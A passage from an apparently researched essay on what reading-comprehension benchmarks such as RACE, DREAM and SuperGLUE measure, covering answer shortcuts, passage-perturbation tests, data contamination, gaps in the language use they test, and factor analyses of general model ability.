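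Crowdworkers who saw only the question and options got about 39 percent of RACE questions right. They and RoBERTa were both right on 18 percent of the questions. This is the overlap one would expect if their correct answers were unrelated, since RoBERTa's accuracy was 47 percent and 0.47 × 0.39 is about 0.18. Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had picked up statistical regularities in the training data that people cannot easily spot.

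### General knowledge

The 57.3 percent that Liusie and colleagues report includes lucky guesses. If their model, a relative of BERT called ELECTRA, knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest among four options, then

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.573

and k is 0.43. On this rough estimate, ELECTRA could answer about four questions in ten without the passage and without luck.

Some of what ELECTRA learned from the enlarged RACE was specific to that dataset. Trained on the options alone, it scored 41.8 percent there but only 21.4 percent on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense reading questions. Chance is 25 percent on both. Trained on questions and options together, it scored 57.3 percent on the enlarged RACE and 54.0 percent on CosmosQA, so its ability to match a question with a sensible answer, which Liusie and colleagues call world knowledge, carried over to CosmosQA.

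To find the individual questions that world knowledge can answer, they measured how sure the model was without the passage. For each question the model gives every option a probability p. The entropy H of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty in bits, and 2 to the power of H is the effective number of options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

N = 2^H

If all four options have a probability of 0.25, H is 2 and N is 4, so the model has ruled nothing out. If one option has a probability of 1, H is 0 and N is 1. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the calculation is

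H = 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.152 + 0.113 = 0.618

N = 2^0.618 ≈ 1.5

The model has four options, but its uncertainty is about the same as if it were choosing among 1.5 equally likely ones.

Liusie and colleagues then took the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and the 100 with the highest, and had three graduate students answer them without the passages. The students got 91.7 percent of the first group right and 31.7 percent of the second. ELECTRA got 99.0 and 24.3 percent right. The low-entropy questions include one about what Google is mainly for and one about whether the charity Make-A-Wish helps sick children, serious officers, famous actors or popular singers.

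People and models agree on the questions that common knowledge settles outright, but these are too few to make their guesses look alike over the whole test. This explains why Liusie and colleagues, who picked the extremes, 200 questions out of 5,642, found agreement, while Berzak and colleagues, who drew a random sample, found that people and RoBERTa guess different questions correctly. The students were also highly educated, and a 14-year-old learner of English might not know what Make-A-Wish does.

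The same method shows which questions do depend on the passage. Liusie and colleagues subtracted the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it, so a question whose entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.618 has a gain of 1.38 bits. On the 50 questions with the largest gain, the students' accuracy rose by 69 points when they were allowed to read the passage, compared with 25 points on the 50 questions with the smallest gain. Average scores do not show this mixture of good and bad questions. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to judge explanations, used 1,000 hand-picked RACE questions and left out those on summaries and world knowledge, because students can answer them without reading carefully.

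A model can answer a question without the passage and still use some understanding of language. One of the low-entropy questions asks whether "scorched" is closest in meaning to burned, cut, enlarged or bent. Picking "burned" requires knowledge of the word's meaning, which is part of language ability but not comprehension of a passage.

### How much of the passage BERT needed

A test can remove some of the information in a passage rather than the whole passage. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) listed twelve skills that reading might require and devised a change to the input for each. For example, they shuffled the words within every sentence to test whether answering the questions requires grammar.

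Let x be an item, y its right answer, f a model and σ a change to the item that removes what a certain skill relies on. If f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y for even one model, the item is solvable without that skill. If a model fails on the changed item, another might still succeed, so failure doesn't prove that the item requires the skill. The method applies only to items that the model answered correctly before the change.

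Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ten datasets, including RACE and one SuperGLUE task, MultiRC, and then changed the test passages. On average, BERT kept 89.2 percent of its original score when only the content words were left (words such as nouns and verbs, without "the", "of" or "not"), 78.5 percent when the words within each sentence were shuffled, and 95.4 percent when the sentences were in random order. They scored MultiRC as accuracy on single answer options.

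| Change to the passage | RACE | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Content words only | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 59.7 | 71.4 |
| All words shuffled | 51.7 | 64.3 |
| All words removed | 41.0 | 61.7 |

Percentages of the original score make the losses look smaller than they are, because a model with no ability left would still guess right some of the time. On RACE, guessing alone would earn 36 percent of BERT's original score. BERT kept 84 percent of its RACE points above chance with content words alone, 79 percent with words shuffled within sentences and 61 percent with all the words shuffled. These figures are still high for passages with little or no grammar.

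People can also answer some questions from altered passages. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and checked whether a person could find good grounds for an answer in the changed passage. When only the content words were left, people could do so for 95 percent of the questions, and BERT answered 90 percent correctly. When all the words were shuffled, the figures were 30 percent for people and 75 percent for BERT. One of the original passages describes a teacher in Florida who starts his class by calling up each student to give them admiration and a high-five. BERT still chose "He praises his students one by one" after the words were shuffled. The sample is small, but the 45-point gap suggests that BERT used some cue that people do not notice.

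In one experiment that favors RACE, Sugawara and colleagues replaced every word in the passage and question with a code that gave only its part of speech, then trained BERT on the altered text. BERT's accuracy on RACE was 26.1 percent, no better than guessing, but it still scored 61.2 on SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of the passage. So patterns of repeated words are enough to answer much of SQuAD but not RACE. Lai and colleagues had hoped for this when they chose to use examinations.

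Sugawara and colleagues also grant that not every question has to test grammar. A question may be hard because the reader must combine several facts, each obvious from a few words. But they argue that if hardly any question depends on grammar, a high score cannot show that a model has mastered grammar.

### Memory of the test

Contamination is the presence of test items or their source texts in a model's training data. The answers to RACE and DREAM are public, and RACE's exams were originally on public websites, so a model trained on web text may have seen passage, question and answer together. SuperGLUE's test labels are private, so even a complete copy of its test files would not reveal the answers. But this protects only the scores on the official test. Some developers of large models instead report results on the validation items, a separate set for use during development, whose labels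 anyone can download.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a widely used collection of web text called C4, distinguishes training data that contain only the text of a test item from training data that also contain its label. Including the label makes the item useless as a test, but including only the text may do little harm. The study found no cases in C4 where text and label appeared together because people had hosted datasets on the web. Text without the label is common. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), exact matches with C4 range from under 2 to over 50 percent of the test items, depending on the GLUE task.

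The highest published counts of RACE and SuperGLUE items that overlap with training data come from looser searches. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google model with 1.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, counts an item as overlapping if any sequence of a certain number of words in it also occurs in the training data. By that rule, 74 percent of RACE's high-school development questions overlap (2,552 of 3,451), as do 58 percent of its middle-school ones (838 of 1,436) and 92 percent of BoolQ validation questions (3,013 of 3,270).

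Such a count does not show that the model had seen the answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports a similar search, using sequences of 13 words, and a manual inspection of some of the matches. In all three datasets checked, the training data contained the source texts but not the questions with their answers. The same is probably true of BoolQ, because its passages come from Wikipedia, which most web collections include, while annotators added the yes/no labels later. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also found BoolQ questions with very high overlap in a more recent collection, and notes that it is often unclear whether the matching text reveals the answer.

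The same reassurance is weaker for RACE, because a website that published an exam passage may well have included the questions and answers on the same page.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts a test item as contaminated only if all its parts apart from the label occur in one document. It ignores labels because they can take many forms (the label "entailment" in RTE may appear as a 0 or a 1), so its counts are an upper limit on the number of exact copies that include the answer. The counts also leave out paraphrases, from which a model might learn just as much. The paper cites an earlier finding that overlap with training data inflated results on Winograd schemas, the kind of puzzle in WSC, which shows that memory can affect scores.

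### Tests of newer models

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers have since run similar tests on much stronger models, mostly with other benchmarks. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions.

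These models can write out their reasoning before they answer, so Balepur and colleagues could look for the methods that produced the scores. They classified 180 samples of this reasoning from three of the models and found that the models sometimes relied on superficial cues. One question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that does not belong in a kitchen. This method no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

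More often the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, when a model tried to infer the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues argue that reconstructing a question from its answer options takes real ability, so a high score on options alone does not always mean that the test or the model is at fault. They cannot rule out that the models remembered some ARC questions, though no guess repeated the original word for word. It is also uncertain how faithfully the models' written reasoning reflects how they chose their answers.

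In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that models trained to reason at length benefit more than other models from seeing the answer options. Given only the options, the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. RACE is among their sources, but the options revealed the most about the answers in ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. They also had models answer in free text, which removes the options but makes marking harder.

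Newer models have been tested without the passage less often. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four small open models correctly answered between 36 and 61 percent of BoolQ questions without the passage. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so even the best model was only 11 points above chance.

*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (October 2026) reports that qwen3.8-flash scored 89.2 percent on MultiRC with the full text, compared with 55.6 for always answering "no". The researchers also cut the passages to a quarter of their sentences. With sentences chosen for one question, the model did better than with a random quarter on that question and on others that depend on the same sentences, and worse on questions that depend on different ones. A model that answered from the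 wording of the options or from general knowledge would not show this pattern.

However, newer models do not always use the passage well. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4 percent on four multiple-choice benchmarks when the passage came before the question and options, but 75.5 percent when it came after. Letting the model reason step by step reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. In *MRCEval* (2025), large commercial models did worse than small open ones on passages that contradict known facts, apparently because they answered from memory. Such passages are a useful check because general knowledge leads to the wrong answer. Sugawara and colleagues had suggested fictional texts for the same reason.

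### Solvable by a shortcut, or solved by one?

Even if a question can be answered by a shortcut, that doesn't prove a model used the shortcut. A student who already knows what Google is for may still read the passage, and a model may also use the passage when it could answer without it.

Liusie and colleagues report that ELECTRA got 42.7 percent of the questions wrong without the passage and scored 27.7 points higher with it. With the passage, it must therefore have got right at least 65 percent of the questions it had missed (27.7 of 42.7). Cues in the question and options cannot explain this gain, because ELECTRA already had them when it got those questions wrong. So it used the passage, though it may have done so partly by matching words, as BERT did.

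In OneStopQA, the right answer usually does not repeat the passage, and one wrong option is always based on a misreading of the crucial lines. RoBERTa, trained only on RACE, scored 85.6 percent on OneStopQA, slightly more than on RACE. The Stanford Attentive Reader, the older network from the RACE paper, fell from 42.8 percent on RACE to 30.2 percent on OneStopQA. If RoBERTa had relied mainly on quirks of RACE, its accuracy should have fallen too. When Berzak and colleagues deleted the crucial lines from the passages, RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 86.0 to 41.1 percent, only four points above its score with no passage.

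The contrast between those two networks shows why "models" shouldn't be treated as one thing. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often cite the failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. His main example is a 2017 study that added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, much as Si and colleagues later added scrambled words. On the two altered versions of the test, the best system of 2017 had F1 scores of 39 and 50. By 2019, XLNet reached 69 and 77, cutting the errors roughly in half. Papers published years later still cited the original study as evidence about neural networks in general. Of ten analyses of pretrained models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

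Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. By this rule, a report of the fall to 34.5 percent on RACE should say that the model was BERT, that RoBERTa soon scored 81.3 on the high-school questions where BERT had scored 64.7, and that Si and colleagues designed the attack to mislead BERT. The result is not evidence about a 2026 model. Bowman's example from SuperGLUE is WSC, on which DeBERTa scored far higher than BERT.

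Findings about the questions themselves last longer. Later models will not need the passage to answer the RACE question about Google either, and a model that knows more can answer more questions of this kind. However, a model may have to train on RACE to learn cues in the wording, and most current models answer without fine-tuning. ELECTRA's 57.3 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would score without the passages. Measuring how much of a current model's RACE score comes from reading would require testing it with and without the passages.

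## Which kinds of language use do the three tests leave out?

SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM require only a few kinds of language use, even from a model that takes no shortcuts. The model never has to write a letter, take part in a conversation or read a whole book, and everything it reads is in English. Most of these gaps result from choices that the test makers explained in their papers, often with good reasons.

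### What SuperGLUE's rules shut out

Wang and colleagues issued a public call for SuperGLUE tasks, received about 30 proposals and checked them against a list of rules. The first rule limited the suite to understanding and reasoning about English texts, which excluded other languages, speech and pictures.

SuperGLUE also required tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do without specialist knowledge, which excluded medical notes and scientific papers. Models therefore don't lose marks for not knowing medicine, but a high score is weak evidence of how well a model reads a patient's file. Licensing would have ruled out many medical datasets anyway, because SuperGLUE needed data that researchers could freely use and share, and medical texts usually require the owner's explicit permission.

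Each task in SuperGLUE had to be hard for BERT but manageable for people, and several proposed tasks about the social side of language did not meet this requirement. One was to spot insincere questions on Quora, meaning those asked to make a point rather than to get an answer. BERT's F1 score was 67.2 and the crowdworkers' was 66.7. Another was to judge from people's written reactions to news stories how much empathy and distress they felt. BERT's estimates of distress correlated with the correct values at 0.55, and the crowdworkers' at only 0.35. A third was to decide whether one snippet from a play continued another. People found this hard because the snippets gave little context and the English was old.

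Wang and colleagues admit that unclear instructions or inattentive workers may have lowered these human scores. Still, a rule that requires people to do well favours language on which readers agree. SuperGLUE's CommitmentBank task is filtered in a similar way and includes only items on which more than 80 percent of the original annotators' judgements agreed.

The rule on scoring had the largest effect. Every task needed an automatic score that corresponds well to human judgement, and Wang and colleagues excluded some text-generation tasks because the usual scores, BLEU and ROUGE, match it poorly. Both measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "The shop shuts at six", the wrong answer "The shop shuts at nine" shares four of its five words, while the correct answer "You can't buy anything there after 6 pm" shares none. SuperGLUE has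 no writing tasks because nobody in 2019 could score writing automatically and reliably.

SuperGLUE's tasks also needed existing public training data, because new datasets are more likely to have undiscovered faults. The suite could therefore cover only what earlier researchers had chosen to collect, which was mostly Wikipedia, news, fiction and dictionary examples. The two exceptions are the BoolQ questions, which are real Google searches, and some CommitmentBank texts, which are transcripts of telephone conversations, including "uh" and false starts.

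The last rule required simple inputs and outputs, so that developers would not focus on building a special system for each task. It excluded QuAC, in which one person asks another a series of questions about a Wikipedia text and later questions depend on earlier ones. QuAC was probably the closest of the named proposals to a real conversation.

### What RACE and DREAM leave out

Lai and colleagues built RACE from only the reading questions in their exam papers. They left out everything with a picture or table, so RACE has no charts or timetables. Their plain text did not preserve underlining or paragraph breaks, so they also removed every question containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph". As a result, few questions are about how a text is organised. The passages are short, averaging 231 words in the middle-school exams and 353 in the high-school ones.

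Lai and colleagues write that their passages cover almost all types of human articles. The topics vary widely, but they acknowledge that the vocabulary and sentence structure are simpler than in news or Wikipedia articles because the exams are for learners of English. A text about philosophy for a 16-year-old learner, for example, uses simpler language than a text by a philosopher.

DREAM's dialogues average 86 tokens and 4.7 turns, although the longest has 48 turns. Sun and colleagues used the proofreading program Grammarly to compare a sample of DREAM with an equal amount of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Grammarly flagged 11 spelling errors in DREAM and 146 in *Friends*. It flagged slightly more grammar errors in DREAM, 23 against 16, which may be because some of the exam writers were not native speakers. DREAM is probably tidier still when compared with real conversation,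 because *Friends* is also scripted, and real speakers interrupt each other and abandon sentences.

Models also read each DREAM dialogue after it has ended, so the test doesn't measure whether they can ask what someone meant, notice that they have been misunderstood or decide when to change the subject.

The table sets out which kinds of language use each test covers.

| Language use | SuperGLUE | RACE | DREAM |
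|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes, from single sentences to news articles | Yes, passages of about 322 words | Yes, dialogues of about 86 tokens |
| Writing | No | No | No |
| Taking part in conversation | No, only reading some transcripts | No | No, only reading dialogues |
| Long documents | No | No | No |
| Other languages | No | No | No |
| Specialist text | No, excluded by rule | No, school level | No, everyday topics |
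| Implied meaning | Partly, mainly in CB and WSC | Partly, such as questions about attitude | Partly, such as speakers' intentions |
| Admitting ignorance | Partly, through the "unknown" label in CB | No | No |

The tests cover implied meaning better than their format suggests. In one DREAM dialogue, Tom refuses to clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again. When he asks for food, his mother replies that he would only be hungry again tomorrow. The question is why she says this, and the right answer is that she wants to correct his bad habit, which neither of them mentions. In one RACE passage, many people "optimistically thought" industry awards would lead to quieter appliances, and the reader has to work out the author's own attitude to the awards. But the options state the possible interpretations in plain words, so the model only has to recognise the right one.

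The three tests almost entirely leave out admitting ignorance. In the CommitmentBank task, "unknown" can be the right label, but relatively few items have it. RTE combines "unknown" and "false" into one label. Every question in RACE and DREAM has one official answer, and a model that declines to answer scores zero, as it would for a wrong answer. The scoring therefore favors guessing when a model doesn't have the answer, which is undesirable in a system that people consult about medicines.

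Some of the "no" entries in the table don't count against the tests. SuperGLUE's stated aim is to measure progress in understanding English, so the lack of writing and of other languages matters only to people who treat the score as a measure of more than that. The lack of long documents and specialist texts is harder to excuse, because reading them is part of understanding English.

### Deciding first what a reader must grasp

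A test maker could write questions for every row of the table and still ask the wrong ones. Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, argue that most reading tests have this fault because their makers look for difficult questions. They compare this to training to be a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look hard. A test maker should instead decide what a reader has to understand for some purpose, and then write questions that cover it.

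One criticism of RACE is that its questions come from exams, which leave out the obvious. A teacher who wants to know whether a 15-year-old has understood a story will not ask whether a character is indoors. We can't assume a machine has such knowledge, and a useful system may need it. The objection to BoolQ, which is part of SuperGLUE, is that researchers started with a question and then looked for a passage that answers it, so the question tests only one point in the passage.

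Dunietz and colleagues developed their alternative, called a template of understanding, for stories. Psychologists have found that readers of stories keep track of where things are, when events happen, what causes them and why people act. In the MIT Technology Review article *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*, Dunietz calls the result a mental model, which readers can use to fill in missing details or imagine how things might have gone otherwise. The template turns these four concerns into questions to ask about any story.

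The paper's shortest example is a story about a dog, Rover, who runs out of the door when Allie arrives, barks when he feels the rain and runs straight back inside.

- **Where?** Rover is in the yard from the moment he runs out until he runs back in, and then in the house until the end.
- **When?** Allie arrives just before Rover runs out, he barks before he runs in, and it is still raining when the story ends.
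- **What caused it?** One could ask why Rover felt the rain. He was outside, and rain falls on things that are outside.
- **Why did he do it?** Rover ran in because he would rather be dry.

The last answer is too short for Dunietz and colleagues. They treat every "why" as a question about why one thing happened rather than another, in this case why Rover ran inside rather than staying where he was. The full answer compares the two courses of action. If he runs in, he will be inside and won't get wet. If he stays, he will be outside and will get wet, because it is raining. Rover prefers not to get wet because most dogs prefer that, and the explanation ends with this piece of general knowledge. Almost none of this is in the story, and a person supplies it without noticing.

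To try the scheme on a real system, they took two stories from RACE. In one, Mr. Green is looking for the Sun Hotel and asks an old man, who offers to show him the way. The two drive twelve miles to a small house, where the old man says that this is his home and the hotel is nine miles back. Two of RACE's five questions are about the trick: why the old man said nothing when they passed the hotel, and how far the hotel was from where they met (three miles). None of the five covers why he offered to come along instead of giving directions, or why his plan worked (Mr. Green didn't know where they were really going).

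Dunietz and colleagues wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about the two stories and tested XLNet, one of the leading models of 2019, on them. The questions fall into 98 groups, and those within a group are different ways of asking for the same information.

| | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions right | 37% | 96% | 15% |
| Whole groups right | 20% | 93% | 4% |

XLNet scored 81.75 percent on RACE itself, so the drop is large. Most groups are pairs, and if XLNet's correct answers had been spread at random, it would have got both versions in a pair right about 14 percent of the time (0.37 × 0.37). Its actual score, in the second row, was 20 percent, so getting one version right made it only a little more likely to get the other right.

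However, the experiment used only two stories, one model and two human readers. Its questions were also unlike those XLNet had trained on, and their wrong options often repeat words from the story, which would mislead a model that matches words even if it had grasped much of the plot. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the style of the questions and not their content. The 37 percent figure is also not evidence of how the models of 2026 would perform.

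The argument for defining comprehension first doesn't depend on that number. A test maker who starts with a definition can say what a score covers. For example, a doctor may want to know why a patient takes no hormone drug after breast cancer, and the answer is in a note saying that she tried three and stopped each because of side effects. Someone building a tool for that doctor needs to know whether it follows sequences of events and reasons, which an average score on assorted hard questions doesn't show.

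Dunietz and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has limits. They call it a minimum, and it leaves out a story's message and its similarity to other stories. They also have no settled way to score free answers. The scheme suits stories because psychology supplies a list of what readers keep track of, but nobody has a comparable list for language ability as a whole. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian and Daumé (2023) reviewed the literature on eight tasks, including question answering, and surveyed practitioners. They found that researchers generally do not define even these individual tasks clearly or consistently.

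### Comparing the tests with what people ask for

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 2,911 English datasets with 94,145 samples of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. Over 80 percent of the datasets drew on Wikipedia or news, and more than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, the two types that make up almost all of SuperGLUE. Nearly all the users wanted the model to write something. About a fifth of their requests were for help with code and another fifth for help with writing, while advice, planning and design made up roughly 3 percent each.

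People who share their chats may not be typical, and counting datasets gives obscure and famous ones equal weight. But a gap this wide would probably remain with a better sample.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, made a more detailed comparison. They began with a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, picked out the work tasks that ChatGPT could do in half the usual time, and derived six common uses from those tasks. They then used Anthropic's records of over four million requests to its Claude models, sorted by work task. The 100 most frequent tasks accounted for just over half of all requests, and Miller and Tang assigned each of them to one or more of the six uses. They then looked for the best match to each use among the benchmarks that developers cite when they release a model. They judged the benchmarks on whether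 the prompts resemble real requests, and on accuracy, clarity, breadth and the effort saved.

| Use | Share of frequent requests | Best benchmark they found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 65.1% | WebDev Arena (people vote on web pages that models build) |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Creative writing in Chatbot Arena (people vote on two texts) |
| Finding information | 16.6% | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
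| Summarizing | 16.6% | MRCR (finding planted items in a long text) |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one request can involve several uses. The second row is the most important finding: people often ask a model to check or improve something they have made, and Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark for this use. They did not review SuperGLUE, RACE or DREAM, but multiple-choice tests in general do badly on Miller and Tang's first criterion, because people rarely give a chatbot four answers to choose from.

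The evidence for the six uses is weaker than the large samples suggest. Ratings produced partly by GPT-3.5 identified the Danish tasks as ones ChatGPT could speed up, so they show where a model might help, not what people ask of it. The paper gives the number of these tasks as 21 in one place and 32 in another. The request records come from a single company and, as Miller and Tang point out, contain a great deal of programming, although a survey they cite found that 88 percent of employees who use AI are not in technical jobs. Sorting requests by work task also hides most private use. The paper chooses MRCR as the best summarizing benchmark but plots scores from FACTS Grounding. MRCR also tests finding planted items, which is not really summarizing.

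Newer benchmarks are closer to real work but cover it unevenly. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The tasks were mostly about computing and mathematics, fields that employ 7.6 percent of American workers. Legal work, most of which happens on computers, accounted for 0.3 percent of the examples. The researchers suggest that test makers prefer tasks with results that are easy to check. SuperGLUE left out writing in 2019 for the same reason.

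A benchmark can also be listed under a kind of language use that it doesn't test. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that 452 public benchmarks cover 24 of 41 types of work activity. One of the 24 is "Assisting and Caring for Others", and its listed benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. A benchmark that tests the right task may still word its requests differently from real users. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 88 percent of real requests to coding agents contain little beyond a brief statement of the problem or the feature wanted, compared with 7 percent of the items in two leading coding benchmarks.

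### Does a test have to resemble its use?

A defender of SuperGLUE can accept all of this and reply that a test need not resemble what it predicts. Drivers don't read eye charts at the wheel, but an eye chart test shows who will be unable to read a road sign. If the models that do best on SuperGLUE also write the best letters, it matters little that SuperGLUE doesn't test letter writing.

To find out whether benchmark scores predict how well models converse, one needs both scores and conversation ratings for the same models. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares scores on standard benchmarks with people's ratings of conversations, but for only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family. With so few, one strong model can produce a high correlation, and the result may not hold for models from other developers.

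Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, report evidence for both sides. They tested ten models on questions from many kinds of work, with another language model as the judge. The models ranked similarly from one kind of work to the next, so results on one kind give some information about performance on others, as the defender claims. But the work-based questions predicted scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, better than general benchmarks did, so a test's resemblance to the target activity improved prediction in this case, even though it may not be necessary.

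Even with a reliable ranking, a law firm would not know whether the top model's summaries are good enough to use. The ranking can also be unreliable when the models are of different kinds, as fine-tuned DeBERTa and the ChatGPT of early 2023 were.

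## If models that do well on one test do well on most, is a narrow test enough?

SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM could indicate general language ability if models that do well on one test also do well on others, and they generally do. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, which included science questions, programming, long documents and professional tasks. All 66 pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that one ranking was no help in predicting the other.

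In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. The figure is usually higher for language models, so the case for using a few tests in place of many is, if anything, stronger for models than for people.

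### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Researchers first put all the tests on the same scale, so that a score of 0 is the average and a score of 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above it. The simplest version then assumes that

score = loading × general level + remainder

or, in symbols,

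z = λg + e

A model's general level, g, is the same on every test, and a test's loading, λ, shows how closely scores on that test follow g. The remainder, e, is the part of a model's score on a test that g doesn't explain. It can come from a special skill, trouble with the answer format or luck.

If g also has a standard deviation of 1 and the remainders are uncorrelated with g, the variance of a test's scores (their standard deviation squared) splits into λ² from the general level and 1 − λ² from the remainder. With a loading of 0.9, the general level accounts for 81 percent of the variance and the remainder for 19 percent. If the remainders on different tests are also uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

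Nobody can observe g, so researchers estimate each test's loading on it from the correlations between tests. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C reproduce all three correlations, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With three tests, such a solution is usually easy to find. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a single factor may not reproduce them all. If it doesn't, researchers add a second factor with its own loadings, then perhaps a third.

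They also need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common one, parallel analysis, compares each factor with the corresponding factor from a table of random numbers of the same size. In Zhu's data, the first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve tests, or 79 percent of the total, while the first factor in random data rarely exceeded 1.79. The second factor accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random numbers could produce, so the rule kept only the first.

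A factor only summarises correlations and does not show that one mechanism inside the models produces all the scores. Krakauer points out that scores on different tests may also be correlated because the models train on much the same text, or because later models are better at everything.

### One factor, three or eight?

Factor studies of language models have found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests, and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the statistical fit was below the usual standard, as one would expect with so few models. The three factors were correlated (comprehension at 0.43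 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning), so a model that was strong in one tended to be above average in the others.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests. According to Kearns, they tried to group the tests by categories of human ability, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

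The clearest evidence for a single factor comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor, whose squares average to that 75 percent, ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

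In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. Their tasks were more varied, but their method also increased the number of factors. They kept enough factors to cover 85 percent of the variation and assumed that the factors are uncorrelated. Under that assumption, anything that helps a model on every task has to be divided among the eight factors. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

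| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 66% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of shared variation |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of all variation |
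| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of all variation |

Percentages of shared variation leave out the variation specific to each test, so they are not comparable with percentages of total variation. Some of the evidence also looks stronger than it is because many of the models counted are closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

### How well does one score predict another?

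Zhu tested the defence by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variation between models. Three factors explained 81 percent, so the average alone captured most of the useful information. These predictions were somewhat easy because the other eleven benchmarks always included three of the same kind.

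Maimon and colleagues ran twelve varied models on a task, then predicted the remaining models' scores on it from those results and the remaining models' performance on other tasks. Predicted and actual scores correlated at more than 0.85 on tasks that resemble others in the set, including SuperGLUE's BoolQ and RTE.

Both studies predicted from many tests, whereas a narrow test has to do the job alone. To see how much that matters, take a test with a loading of 0.87, roughly the value at which the general level accounts for 75 percent of the variation. The variance of the remainder is

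1 − 0.87² = 0.243

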